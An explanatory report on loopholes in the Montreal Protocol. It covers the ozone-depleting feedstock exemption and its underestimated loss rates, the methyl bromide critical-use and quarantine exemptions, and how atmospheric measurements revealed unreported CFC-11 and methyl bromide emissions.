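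For the other feedstocks, a 2022 scientific assessment estimated losses of 2% to 4%. In 2024, TEAP added up assumed losses at each stage and estimated a total of 3.6%, with 2.5% lost in production, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% in conversion to the final product. About 70% of the estimated loss happens before the feedstock leaves the plant that made it, but the original argument for the exemption concerned only the final reaction.

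Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, which has an ODP of 1.1, and uses it all as feedstock. Its counted production is zero. If 0.5% is lost, 50 tonnes escape, or 55 ODP-tonnes. If 4.3% is lost, 430 tonnes escape, or 473 ODP-tonnes.

The same calculation gives very different results for other feedstocks because their ODPs differ so much. The table uses the treaty's ODPs and the loss rates that Reimann and colleagues adopted.

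| 10,000 t of feedstock | ODP | Loss rate now assessed | Emitted at 0.5% loss (ODP-tonnes) | Emitted at the assessed rate (ODP-tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 4.3% | 55 | 473 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 40 | 288 |
| HCFC-142b | 0.065 | 3.6% | 3 | 23 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 3.6% | 3 | 20 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 3.6% | 500 | 3,600 |

A tonne of carbon tetrachloride used as feedstock does about 24 times as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne of HCFC-22. Halon-1301 does even more damage per tonne, but factories make much less of it.

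### The products behind the growth

Reported feedstock use has risen 163% by weight since 2000. Between 2014 and 2024, use grew fastest for HCFC-22, carbon tetrachloride, HCFC-142b, and CFC-113 counted together with CFC-113a, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement. Three groups of products account for most of the demand.

- **Refrigerants and foam-blowing gases.** Manufacturers use ozone-depleting feedstocks to make HFCs, and also hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer gases that break down quickly and warm the climate far less. Carbon tetrachloride is a feedstock for several HFOs. Its use as feedstock grew by 4% to 5% a year between 2014 and 2024, mainly for this reason.
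- **Fluorinated plastics.** HCFC-22 goes into PTFE and related polymers, and HCFC-142b into the battery plastic polyvinylidene fluoride.
- **Smaller specialities.** Halon-1301 is a feedstock for medicines and for the insecticide fipronil, and CFC-113a for various other chemicals.

Refrigerants show how a limit in one part of the treaty can add to emissions in another, even when chemical companies do what the treaty encourages. About a third of CFC-113 and CFC-113a production now goes into making HFC-134a, so a banned CFC is still made as raw material for a CFC substitute. Because HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, the Parties agreed to phase them down in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. Users are now switching to HFOs, which increases demand for carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock.

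Some of the emissions are unwanted by-products. Plants in the supply chain for the plastic PVC emitted about 5,000 tonnes of by-product carbon tetrachloride in 2022. Making the refrigerant HFC-125 also produces small amounts of CFC-115 and CFC-114. Reimann and colleagues noted that plants have no use for these by-products and could separate and destroy them.

HCFC-22 is behind most of the recent growth in feedstock emissions by tonnage, but carbon tetrachloride does the most to delay ozone recovery. TEAP's committee on chemicals told a July 2026 working-group meeting in Bangkok that demand for tetrafluoroethylene and hexafluoropropylene, the raw materials for PTFE-type plastics, was the main cause of this growth, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Factories make both from HCFC-22. Reimann and colleagues found that carbon tetrachloride contributed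 most to the gap between high and low losses, because it has twenty times the ODP of HCFC-22.

### Three scenarios to 2100

Reimann and colleagues projected emissions from 2024 to 2100 in three scenarios. All three include gas still escaping from old equipment and other existing sources. They differ in how much feedstock escapes:

| Scenario | Feedstock loss from 2024 | Emissions in 2050 (thousand ODP-tonnes) | Chlorine returns to its 1980 level |
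|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 3.6%, or 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride | 63 (55–75) | 2073 (2072–2077) |
| Low | 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| Zero | None | 15 | 2065 |

The researchers first estimated past emissions from air samples that two monitoring networks collected at remote sites. They then projected feedstock production for each chemical from its trend between 2014 and 2024, adjusted for expected changes in the products made from it. In their projection, carbon tetrachloride production grows 4% a year until 2034 and then stays level. HCFC-22 production grows 4% a year until 2050. HCFC-142b production grows 6% a year until 2034 and 4% a year until 2050, more than tripling overall. Production of feedstocks used only for HFCs declines as the Kigali limits tighten, and production of every feedstock is constant after 2050.

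Multiplying production by the loss rate gives emissions. An atmospheric model then used the lifetime of each gas to convert emissions into future concentrations. The researchers combined these concentrations into effective chlorine and compared the result with 1,071 parts per trillion, the 1980 level over the middle latitudes and a common benchmark for ozone recovery.

Total emissions in 2024 were about 90,000 ODP-tonnes. Under business as usual, they would fall by less than a third by 2050, because growing feedstock losses partly offset the decline in releases from old equipment.

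If plants had lost only the assumed 0.5% of their feedstocks, the exemption would have delayed recovery by about one year compared with no feedstock losses. That would have been a small drawback to letting industry keep making plastics and medicines. The other seven years of delay come from plants losing more than assumed.

The seven-year delay has a published range of 6 to 11 years, which reflects different growth rates for feedstock production, with loss rates held fixed. If production of every feedstock kept growing until 2050 as it did in the last decade, the delay would be well above ten years. The loss rate for halon-1301 may also be much higher than 3.6%. TEAP has discussed a figure of 26%, which would add another four years, but Reimann and colleagues found the evidence for it inconclusive.

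They also assumed in every scenario that carbon tetrachloride emissions from old or unexplained sources would fall by 5% a year. These emissions were about 21,000 tonnes in 2022, nearly a quarter of all emissions when weighted by ODP. If these emissions fall more slowly, recovery will come later even with no feedstock losses.

The extra years would also come near the end of the recovery, when most of the lost ozone has returned. A year of delay in the 2060s therefore exposes people to less additional ultraviolet radiation than a year at the peak of ozone loss would have. The effect on the climate comes sooner. In 2050 the gap between high and low chemical losses is equivalent to about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.8% of the carbon dioxide people emitted in 2024.

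### The industry's reply

The fluorochemical industry responded in June 2026 with *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026). It made three main points.

The industry first argued that tonnage is a misleading measure of feedstock growth. Weighted by ODP, feedstock use peaked in 1993, fell to a low in 1998, and rose to a second peak in 2022, still below the 1993 level. Most of the increase in tonnes since 1993 comes from chemicals with low ODPs, such as HCFC-22. This is a fair criticism of the 163% figure, which overstates the growth in potential damage and starts in 2000, close to the low point. But the industry's comparison starts at the 1993 peak.

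This argument does not affect the seven-year estimate, because Reimann and colleagues modelled each gas separately. Their result doesn't depend on feedstock use being higher than in 1993. At that time, factories were still making large amounts of CFCs for refrigerators and foams, so feedstock losses were a small part of the problem. Now that production for those uses has almost ended, similar losses are a much larger part of it.

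The industry also pointed to Europe, where companies reported losing 0.03% of the feedstock they used in 2024. That is 120 times lower than 3.6%, but the two rates appear to cover different losses. The European rate is for feedstock use, whereas most of the 3.6% comes from making the chemicals. European users must also report losses in transport and storage, so the closest comparison is with the 0.6% for conversion, or 1.1% if distribution is included. The European rate is still 20 to 37 times lower than these.

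The companies report these emissions themselves, and the global total is little help in checking them because the EU accounts for less than 5% of feedstock production and use. If 5% of the world's feedstock had losses of 0.03%, losses on the rest would only have to be about 3.8% for the average to be 3.6%. The industry acknowledged that lower European emissions would barely change the global rate. If the European figure is accurate, it suggests that very low losses are technically possible, which strengthens the case for requiring them elsewhere.

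The strongest of the three points concerns the evidence for the 2% to 4% range of loss rates. The lower end came from methyl chloroform, a useful test because almost none remains in old equipment. In 2019 its global emissions, estimated from air measurements, equalled about 2% of reported production. But the ocean now appears to be releasing methyl chloroform it absorbed decades ago, and this may account for up to 30% of the emissions that scientists had attributed to industry. Without that share, the loss rate would be about 1.4%. The upper end was a standard default for fluorochemical production and did not come from air measurements.

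The 3.6% is therefore less certain than the agreement between the two methods suggests. TEAP's committee gave a likely range of 1.5% to 6.1%. If the delay increases in proportion to the loss rate, 1.5% implies a delay of about two years and 6.1% a delay of more than ten. Even 1.4% is almost three times the rate that TEAP assumed in 1994. The doubts about methyl chloroform do not affect the 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride, the gas that matters most, because that figure is based on carbon tetrachloride's own emissions record.

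### Gaming or a bad assumption?

Several explanations could account for the gap between the emissions implied by the old loss rate and those that scientists now measure. Ferris cited a 2014 report in which the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, listed three. Companies might have diverted feedstock to banned uses, which would be dishonest. The other two explanations don't necessarily involve dishonesty. Plants might have lost more feedstock than expected, or countries might have used more than they reported.

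Higher losses can explain most of what scientists have found. TEAP based its 3.6% figure on ordinary leaks from modern plants, with no allowance for illegal sales. Commercial demand explains the growth in feedstock use. When the Parties wrote the exemption, companies made many of the products driving that growth in much smaller amounts, or not at all.

*Narrow or Eliminate The Feedstock Exemption* (Andersen and Ferris, 2026) took a harsher view, saying that illegal trade was rampant and that air monitoring had exposed "industry deception". The revised loss rates alone cannot show deception, which would require manufacturers to have known that their losses were higher when they supplied reassuring estimates. The paper also quoted Decision IV/12 as exempting "unauthorized" production, but that word does not appear in the decision's text as Ferris quoted it elsewhere. The difference matters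 because the decision covers accidental production and does not protect a company that makes a controlled gas illegally.

A mass balance could help an inspector tell diversion from ordinary losses. At full conversion, 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 yields about 5,800 tonnes of tetrafluoroethylene. If a plant reports using that much HCFC-22 and makes 5,500 tonnes, it has lost about 5% to leaks and side reactions. If it makes only 4,000 tonnes, about 30% of its feedstock is unaccounted for, and the inspector would have good reason to check its sales records.

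The exemption also weakens the incentive to prevent losses. A plant that leaks carbon tetrachloride pays for the lost material, but its country's count does not change. Some leaks will therefore cost the company more to fix than the gas is worth, even when fixing them would be worthwhile for everyone else, and a plant manager can leave them alone without gaming the count.

The assumption was reasonable in 1990, but researchers were publishing evidence against it by 2016, when a report on carbon tetrachloride proposed higher feedstock losses. Governments have kept the exemption since then, despite good reasons to doubt the figure it was based on.

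### Proposals to narrow the exemption

Gonzalez, Sherman and colleagues (2021), in *Narrowing feedstock exemptions under the Montreal Protocol has multiple environmental benefits*, proposed using the treaty's adjustment procedure to narrow the exemption while keeping it for essential uses with time limits. An adjustment takes effect automatically, whereas an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. By July 2026, almost ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 25 of the 198 Parties had not ratified it. The researchers also argued that limiting feedstocks would reduce plastic pollution, since much of the feedstock ends up in plastics.

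Andersen and Ferris made the idea more specific in a presentation to the Accra-Helsinki Group on Sustainable Cooling on 13 July 2026, the same week the Parties' working group met in Bangkok. They suggested cutting feedstock use of both ozone-depleting substances and HFCs by 10% a year. If each cut were 10% of the starting level, feedstock use would end within ten years. If each were 10% of the previous year's level, about 35% would remain after ten years.

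Companies could apply for exemptions under the test that the Parties adopted in 1992 for other essential uses. The use would have to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. The applicant would also have to minimise emissions and show that recycled stocks could not meet the need. In an emergency, the treaty's secretariat could approve up to 20 tonnes per request after consulting TEAP.

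Andersen and Ferris justified such deep cuts by describing the products as mostly plastics that are unimportant to society. That is hard to accept for batteries and medicines, although the essential-use test might protect some of them. HFOs are a harder problem because a steep cut in carbon tetrachloride would make them scarcer just as countries are relying on them to replace HFCs, so some users might keep HFCs for longer. Andersen and Ferris want TEAP to check whether the replacements are better for the environment.

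In the scenarios, cutting losses to 0.5% would avoid about seven of the eight years of delay without reducing feedstock use. A limit on emissions, like the one for process agents, would address the damage directly and leave companies free to make the products. But it would need reliable measurements at each plant, and companies would have an incentive to understate their losses. A cut in feedstock use is easier to check from production and trade records, though it restricts well-run plants as much as leaky ones.

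The Parties have moved more slowly than either proposal called for. In 2024 they adopted a decision on minimising emissions from feedstocks. Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, listed feedstock uses as a key issue for their November 2025 meeting, but the Parties postponed a decision on them. At the Bangkok meeting in July 2026, TEAP's chemicals committee reminded delegates that the treaty does not limit feedstock use, and promised new estimates in its next report.

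The Parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The agenda in the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) had no separate item on feedstocks. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that a group of civil society organisations, in a statement to the meeting, listed emissions from fluorochemical production among the emerging threats to the ozone layer. The Parties adopted 22 decisions. The Ozone Secretariat's summary includes none on feedstocks, and the deduction for feedstock remains in place. The closest was a decision on HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. It encourages countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements but does not require them to.

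## Why is methyl bromide still used after its phase-out?

The Parties created two exemptions to the phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide. Growers who wanted to keep using it had to apply for a critical-use exemption, which lapsed unless the Parties renewed it. Companies that fumigate traded goods against pests have an exemption with no expiry date or limit, and they need no approval from the Parties. Comparing the two helps show how much an expiry date matters, though growers and port fumigators also differ in other ways. The feedstock deduction has no end date either, so nobody has to ask the Parties to renew it.

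### The gas and its phase-out

Methyl bromide is a colourless, odourless gas that kills insects, fungi and weeds. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, growers inject it about two feet into the ground before planting and cover the soil with plastic, but 50% to 95% of it reaches the air. Fumigators also use it on grain, timber, fruit and buildings. It can damage people's nervous systems and lungs.

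Bromine from methyl bromide destroys stratospheric ozone about 60 times as effectively as chlorine, but methyl bromide lasts only about 0.8 years in the air, so its ozone depletion potential (ODP) is 0.6. Salt marshes, fungi and some crops also release it. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplained high and persistent methyl bromide emissions in China*, noted that natural and human sources together made up 20% of the world's ODP-weighted emissions in 2020.

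The Parties listed methyl bromide in 1992. Developed countries had to freeze production and consumption in 1995, cut them by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003, and end them in 2005. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2002, cut them by 20% by 2005 and end them by 2015. The United States had planned to stop production by January 2001, but Congress extended the deadline to January 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

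### Critical uses

In 1997 the Parties agreed that a use of methyl bromide was critical only if a government found that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and if the users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Users also had to limit emissions and draw on existing stocks first.

Governments nominated uses crop by crop. A technical committee reviewed each nomination, and the Parties decided at their annual meeting. Each exemption they granted covered a specific tonnage for a specific year. In 2024, for example, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gave the committee's interim recommendations in May, and a further report followed in August.

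Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that industrialised countries first received exemptions for more than 15,100 tonnes for 2005, over two decisions. For 2006 they received more than 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 tonnes provisionally. The 2005 total was about a quarter of the roughly 62,000 tonnes a year that the phase-out eventually removed.

The United States was the largest applicant. In a July 2005 list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005), American field peppers alone account for 437 tonnes, more than four times the combined total for Australia, Canada and Japan. The American entries also include dry-cured ham, cocoa beans and less than a tonne for eggplant research.

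Most of the argument was about the word "feasible". Developed countries said that methyl bromide had no economically viable substitute. Down To Earth had earlier reported on the exemptions under the headline "Disruptive US". A treatment can kill the pest and still fail an economic test if it costs more or lowers the yield, and the growers who want the exemption know those costs best. Feasibility also changes as substitutes get cheaper, which is a good reason to reassess it every year. A country that held old gas could ask for new production it didn't need, so the Parties required applicants to report their stocks. Their 2024 decision also said that all parties should strive to respect the committee's results, which suggests that some had not always done so.

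The exemption shrank anyway. American crop use fell from about 60 million pounds (27,000 tonnes) in 1998 to about 7.5 million pounds (3,400 tonnes) in 2013, according to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality. California's strawberry growers kept their exemption until 2015, and China received exemptions of about 100 tonnes a year for ginger from 2015 to 2018. By 2024 critical uses worldwide came to less than 40 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2024). Only one country held an exemption for 2025, and no government nominated a use in 2026.

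### Quarantine and pre-shipment uses

A quarantine treatment aims to stop an officially controlled pest from entering or spreading. A pre-shipment treatment takes place within 21 days before export to meet an official requirement, even if the pests are ordinary ones. Countries report the methyl bromide used for both, but the treaty doesn't count it toward the capped total. National authorities decide which treatments qualify.

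The Ozone Secretariat described this use as fairly constant at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, and said 17 countries accounted for about 94% of it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* puts it at about 8,000 tonnes for 2024, after a fall of about 20% over the past few years. India reported 1,706 tonnes and the United States about 1,600, together two-fifths of the total. Australia, Vietnam and Pakistan are also among the largest users.

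| | Critical uses | Quarantine and pre-shipment uses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The Parties, for a stated use and year | National authorities |
| International limit | A tonnage for each grant | None |
| Around 2005 | More than 15,100 t permitted for 2005 | About 10,000 t used |
| 2024 | Less than 40 t | About 8,000 t used |
| 2026 | No nominations | Exemption still open |

Permitted and reported tonnes are slightly different measures, but that is not enough to explain the gap between a fall of more than 99% and one of about 20%.

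### Stretching the word "quarantine"

The clearest dispute concerns plant nurseries, which fumigate soil before planting so that the young plants they sell do not carry pests to other farms. Only the United States classes this as quarantine use. Other countries treated it as a controlled use, so growers there had to phase it out or obtain a critical-use exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reported up to 1,476 tonnes of American nursery use in 2009. It believes use has since fallen but has no accurate data.

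California's published pesticide records allow a partial check. *Exceptional use* (Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston, 2026) found that methyl bromide was used in 36 of the state's 58 counties between 2016 and 2022. Non-agricultural fumigation, mostly of traded goods, used 582 tonnes in that period, or about 83 tonnes a year. *Long-Banned Pesticide Still Showing Up In Long Beach And Other Communities* (Briscoe, 2026) reported that all uses totaled more than 12 million pounds between 2016 and 2023, or about 680 tonnes a year.

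The difference, nearly 600 tonnes a year, went to soil, nurseries and other uses. The four counties that used the most methyl bromide were all mainly agricultural, and their leading uses were soil fumigation and nurseries. If most of those 600 tonnes went to nurseries under the quarantine exemption, they would equal more than a third of what the United States reports as quarantine use. The comparison is rough, because national figures count production and trade while the state records applications.

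American officials were already defining the category before the phase-out took effect. In June 2004, six months before the deadline, the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service published an environmental assessment, *Rule for Recognizing Uses of Methyl Bromide as Official Quarantine Use* (2004). Such a rule need not be an evasion, since some official body has to decide which pests matter. But it lets the department that looks after farmers' interests decide which uses fall under an uncapped exemption, and no international committee reviews the individual uses.

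Many countries also confuse quarantine with pre-shipment treatment in their reports, where the panel has found other errors too. For years El Salvador reported about 200 tonnes annually, apparently because a regional plant-health body based there imports the gas for several countries.

### Does quarantine simply have fewer substitutes?

Quarantine use may have persisted because methyl bromide is harder to replace there. A strawberry grower whose new treatment works badly loses part of a crop, but a failed quarantine treatment can let a pest into a country for good. Regulators therefore want very strong evidence for each pest and product, often of a 99.9968% kill rate. The importing country may also dictate the treatment, as India does by requiring Uruguay to fumigate logs with methyl bromide before shipping. New Zealand recently approved another gas, ethane dinitrile, for export logs, but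 its trading partners still have to accept it. Heat can spoil fresh fruit, and irradiation plants are scarce and expensive.

A lack of alternatives only partly explains why methyl bromide is still used. For pre-shipment uses, the panel considers several alternatives safer and at least as effective. China switched to heat for treating wooden packaging, which cut its methyl bromide use there from about 300 tonnes a year in 2012–2014 to 2 tonnes in 2023. In Japan, exporters heat used cars to 60°C for ten minutes to kill a stink bug that Kenya treats with methyl bromide. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, partly by using phosphine gas in ships' holds and stripping bark from logs. Some of that use moved abroad, because New Zealand also arranged for logs to be fumigated on arrival in India. Similar shifts may explain part of the recent fall in developed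 countries, where use is now about half that of developing countries.

Nurseries are the fairest comparison because the work is much the same in every country but the legal category differs. Countries phased out methyl bromide where nursery soil fell under the critical-use rules. In the United States, where quarantine rules applied, growers kept using it, probably at a lower level. Soils and pests vary from place to place, so the comparison doesn't prove that the legal category caused the difference, but a shortage of substitutes cannot easily explain it.

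Growers with critical-use exemptions also said in 2004 that they had no viable substitute. That may have been true then, but they had to make the case again with new evidence at each yearly review, which quarantine users have never had to do internationally. When quarantine users have cut back, it has often been because of worker-exposure rules, pressure from trading partners, or cost.

### Unreported use in the air record

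By the standard estimate, fumigators release about 84% of the methyl bromide they use for quarantine and pre-shipment, so 8,000 tonnes of use puts about 6,700 tonnes into the air. That is about 4,000 ODP-tonnes a year. It is much less than the roughly 90,000 ODP-tonnes that Reimann and colleagues estimated for 2024, but no reduction schedule applies to it. The gas's concentration in the air fell from 9.2 parts per trillion in the late 1990s to 6.6 in 2015, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019.

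Air measurements also point to emissions that reports do not cover. Choi, Park and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Top-down and bottom-up estimates of anthropogenic methyl bromide emissions from eastern China* that the region emitted 4,100 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2019, based on readings from Jeju Island in South Korea. That was about 2,900 tonnes a year more than reported use implied, and they thought unreported or misreported fumigation was the most likely cause. Hu and colleagues used measurements from ten stations inside China to estimate national emissions of 9,200 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2020, but the sources they could identify accounted for only 3,700. Emissions did not fall significantly over the decade, even though China's main phase-out date was 2015.

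Hu and colleagues were more cautious about the cause. Chinese authorities had punished illegal production and sales between 2010 and 2014, and further cases came to light in Shandong province in 2020, but nobody knows how much these cases added to emissions. Rice paddies, salt marshes and rapeseed may release more methyl bromide than scientists assume, and some sources may still be unknown.

It is right to be cautious about attributing China's unexplained methyl bromide emissions to unreported fumigation, because natural processes worldwide remove about 40,000 tonnes a year more of the gas than all known sources supply. Half of China's emissions come from an eastern strip with an eighth of its land, which is consistent with fumigation at ports but also with dense farming. If fumigation did account for China's whole gap of 5,500 tonnes, the country's unreported emissions would nearly match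 those from all reported quarantine and pre-shipment use worldwide.

### Recapture and tighter limits

In 2026 the panel suggested that the Parties limit the exemption for pre-shipment uses, keep it for genuine quarantine, and do more to prevent emissions. It estimated that these steps could avoid about as much in emissions as the critical-use process had removed. That looks optimistic unless countries also capture most of the gas from the remaining quarantine treatments.

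Capturing methyl bromide after use works in at least one port. At Tauranga in New Zealand, fumigators draw the used gas through activated carbon. The company that does the work reports that only about 0.8 of the 40 tonnes used on export logs escaped. New Zealand had lowered its exposure limit from 5 parts per million to 1, and treatment costs doubled, which made bark removal more attractive. Capture suits sealed stacks and containers but would be much harder for nursery soil, where the gas seeps out across whole fields.

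Several other countries have adopted or plan similar exposure limits, which will require wider safety zones at ports that have little room for them. Some users may switch to sulfuryl fluoride, which does not harm ozone but is a strong greenhouse gas. *Replacing Methyl Bromide with Sulfuryl Fluoride* (Graziosi, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that European emissions of methyl bromide fell markedly while those of sulfuryl fluoride rose until about 2020.

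The supply of methyl bromide may change before the rules do. India and the United States make more than three-quarters of the world's methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment, and the only American producer plans to stop production at the end of 2026. American users will then need imports, stocks or another treatment.

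## How did measuring the air expose what reports missed?

Researchers found the unexplained methyl bromide over China by comparing two estimates of the same emissions. A bottom-up estimate applies assumed loss rates to reported production and use, so it misses whatever the reports omit. A top-down estimate starts from concentrations in the air, which reflect all emissions, reported or not.

The same comparison has shown large gaps for three other chemicals. Unreported production explains most of the gap for CFC-11, and wrong assumptions about factory losses explain much of the gap for carbon tetrachloride. Nobody has fully explained the gap for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22.

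### Sampling clean air

Most of the readings come from two networks, NOAA's and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international group of research stations. Both grew out of programmes that began in the late 1970s. Their stations are mostly in remote places such as Tasmania, American Samoa and the west coast of Ireland, where the air has usually mixed for a long time since it last passed over a factory.

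AGAGE runs automatic instruments at its stations. NOAA has some too, and its staff also fill pairs of flasks about once a week at 12 sites, when the wind is blowing from a clean direction, and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. There a gas chromatograph separates the gases so that a detector can measure each one. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that CFC-11 measurements from the two flasks in a pair typically differed by 0.25 parts per trillion (ppt), or about 0.1%.

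CFC-11 is easier to account for than methyl bromide, which also has natural sources. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, noted that air trapped in old polar snow before factories made the gas contains no detectable amount of it. All the CFC-11 in the air today is therefore man-made.

### The balance for a single box

The simplest top-down estimate treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box, as the rough calculation for methyl chloroform did. Emissions add gas to the box and chemical destruction removes it. A gas with an average lifetime of 52 years, the best estimate for CFC-11, loses about one fifty-second of its total each year. This gives:

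- change in amount = emissions − (amount ÷ lifetime)
- emissions = change in amount + (amount ÷ lifetime)

In 2017 the air held about 229 ppt of CFC-11, and the concentration was falling by about 1.1 ppt a year. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,400 tonnes, a figure that follows from the mass of the atmosphere and the weight of a CFC-11 molecule. The calculation is then:

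1. The amount in the air is 229 × 24,400, or about 5.59 million tonnes.
2. Destruction removes 5.59 million ÷ 52, or about 107,500 tonnes a year.
3. The amount changes by −1.1 × 24,400, or about −26,800 tonnes a year.
4. Emissions are 107,500 − 26,800, or about 80,700 tonnes a year.

Using the same lifetime and a slightly more detailed model, researchers estimated average annual emissions for 2014–2017 at 80,000 ± 5,000 tonnes from NOAA's readings and 74,000 ± 5,000 tonnes from AGAGE's. Without any emissions, the concentration would have fallen by about 4.4 ppt a year, so new releases were replacing about three-quarters of what sunlight destroyed.

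The least certain input is the lifetime, which could be from 43 to 67 years. The table shows the calculation across that range and compares it with 2002–2012, when the concentration averaged about 247 ppt and fell by 2.1 ppt a year.

| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 (thousand t a year) | Emissions, around 2017 (thousand t a year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 89 | 103 | 14 |
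| 52 years | 65 | 81 | 16 |
| 67 years | 39 | 57 | 18 |

Estimated emissions almost double between the longest assumed lifetime and the shortest, but the estimated increase barely changes. Top-down estimates are therefore much more reliable for detecting a change in emissions than for determining their absolute level.

Real models divide the air into more boxes. Montzka and colleagues used three, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. AGAGE's model has twelve. Most factories are in the Northern Hemisphere and air takes about a year to cross the equator, so northern air holds slightly more of any industrial gas that is still being released. This difference grows when emissions rise, so researchers can use it to check the global balance.

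### From a global total to a region

To find where a gas comes from, researchers need stations downwind of likely sources. The Gosan station, on Jeju Island in South Korea, receives clean ocean air on some days and polluted air from the Asian mainland on others. The polluted air appears in the record as a spike above the background.

Regional inverse modelling works backwards from these spikes. Researchers use weather data to simulate how the air reached the station and calculate how much a tonne released in each region would have raised each reading. They then look for the regional emissions that best reproduce all the readings.

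Suppose there are only two regions, A and B. With Monday's wind, every 1,000 tonnes a year from A adds 2 ppt at the station, and every 1,000 tonnes from B adds 0.5 ppt. By Thursday the wind has shifted and the two figures are swapped. If the station reads 15 ppt above background on Monday and 7.5 ppt on Thursday, then A must emit 7,000 tonnes a year and B 2,000.

A real map has hundreds of squares, and the readings and simulated winds are inexact, so many different maps could fit the data about equally well. Researchers usually start with a prior estimate, for example one based on population or past use, and adjust it to fit the readings. Where the wind seldom carries air from a square to a station, the result stays close to the prior estimate and reveals little about that square.

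A quicker method compares two gases in the same plume. If CFC-11 rises and falls with HCFC-22, and the region's HCFC-22 emissions are roughly known, the ratio of the two gases gives a rough estimate of CFC-11 emissions.

### CFC-11: a banned gas that came back

After production ended, CFC-11 should have kept escaping from banks, researchers' term for the gas still held in old foam, refrigerators and other products. In 2008 banks held about 1.4 million tonnes, mostly in insulating foam. Emissions should have declined as the banks emptied, but the figures from Montzka and colleagues, which assume a lifetime of 57.5 years for the gas, don't match that expectation.

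| Year | Emissions estimated from the air (thousand t) | Reported production (thousand t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54.4 ± 2.1 | 31.8 |
| 2006 | 50.8 ± 2.4 | 10.9 |
| 2010 | 51.1 ± 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 50.9 ± 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 ± 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 ± 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 2016 | 68.0 ± 6.4 | No figure |

Emissions larger than production are normal while banks are emptying. The warning sign was that emissions held steady for ten years while reported production fell almost to zero, and that emissions then rose. Emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year more than in 2002–2012.

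Montzka and colleagues had three signs of a new source of CFC-11. Its global concentration was falling about half as fast as before, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by about half. The third sign came from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives some air from eastern Asia each autumn. HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two gases that the region emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together there since at least 2009. CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012.

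They then tested other explanations, including changes in the winds that carry gas to the stratosphere, which could also slow the decline. Simulations suggested that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but they could not reproduce the growing difference between the hemispheres without higher emissions. Chipperfield and colleagues later corrected for air movement and still found a rise of 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, so the winds probably did not account for as much as half of the increase.

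Old foam was an unlikely source as well. To explain the emissions without new production, the share of the banks that escapes each year would have had to double over about 15 years. Any surge from demolished buildings should have appeared first in developed countries, which used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling. Accidental production in HCFC-22 plants was possible, but the amounts would probably have been small. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it. They pointed to eastern Asia but did not name a country.

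The regional evidence came in 2019. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* described growing spikes after 2012 at Gosan and at Hateruma, a Japanese island, while stations elsewhere were consistent with falling emissions. The researchers' own account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, attributed the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Chipperfield and colleagues put the rise in eastern China at 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year, or 60% ± 40% of the global increase. Within that margin, eastern China could have caused anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of the global increase.

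Measurements of other gases suggested that the CFC-11 came from production rather than leaking foam. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, rose from 6,000 ± 1,400 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 ± 2,000 in 2014–2017, then returned to the earlier level. Old foam would not release carbon tetrachloride in step with CFC-11.

Investigators on the ground supplied evidence that air samples could not. *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), reports that more than 85% of the companies surveyed in China's polyurethane foam industry confirmed that they used CFC-11. Chinese enforcement figures did not match the extent of what the EIA found or explain the scale of the emissions. The survey is evidence of widespread use, but it does not show how many tonnes of CFC-11 the companies used or who supplied it.

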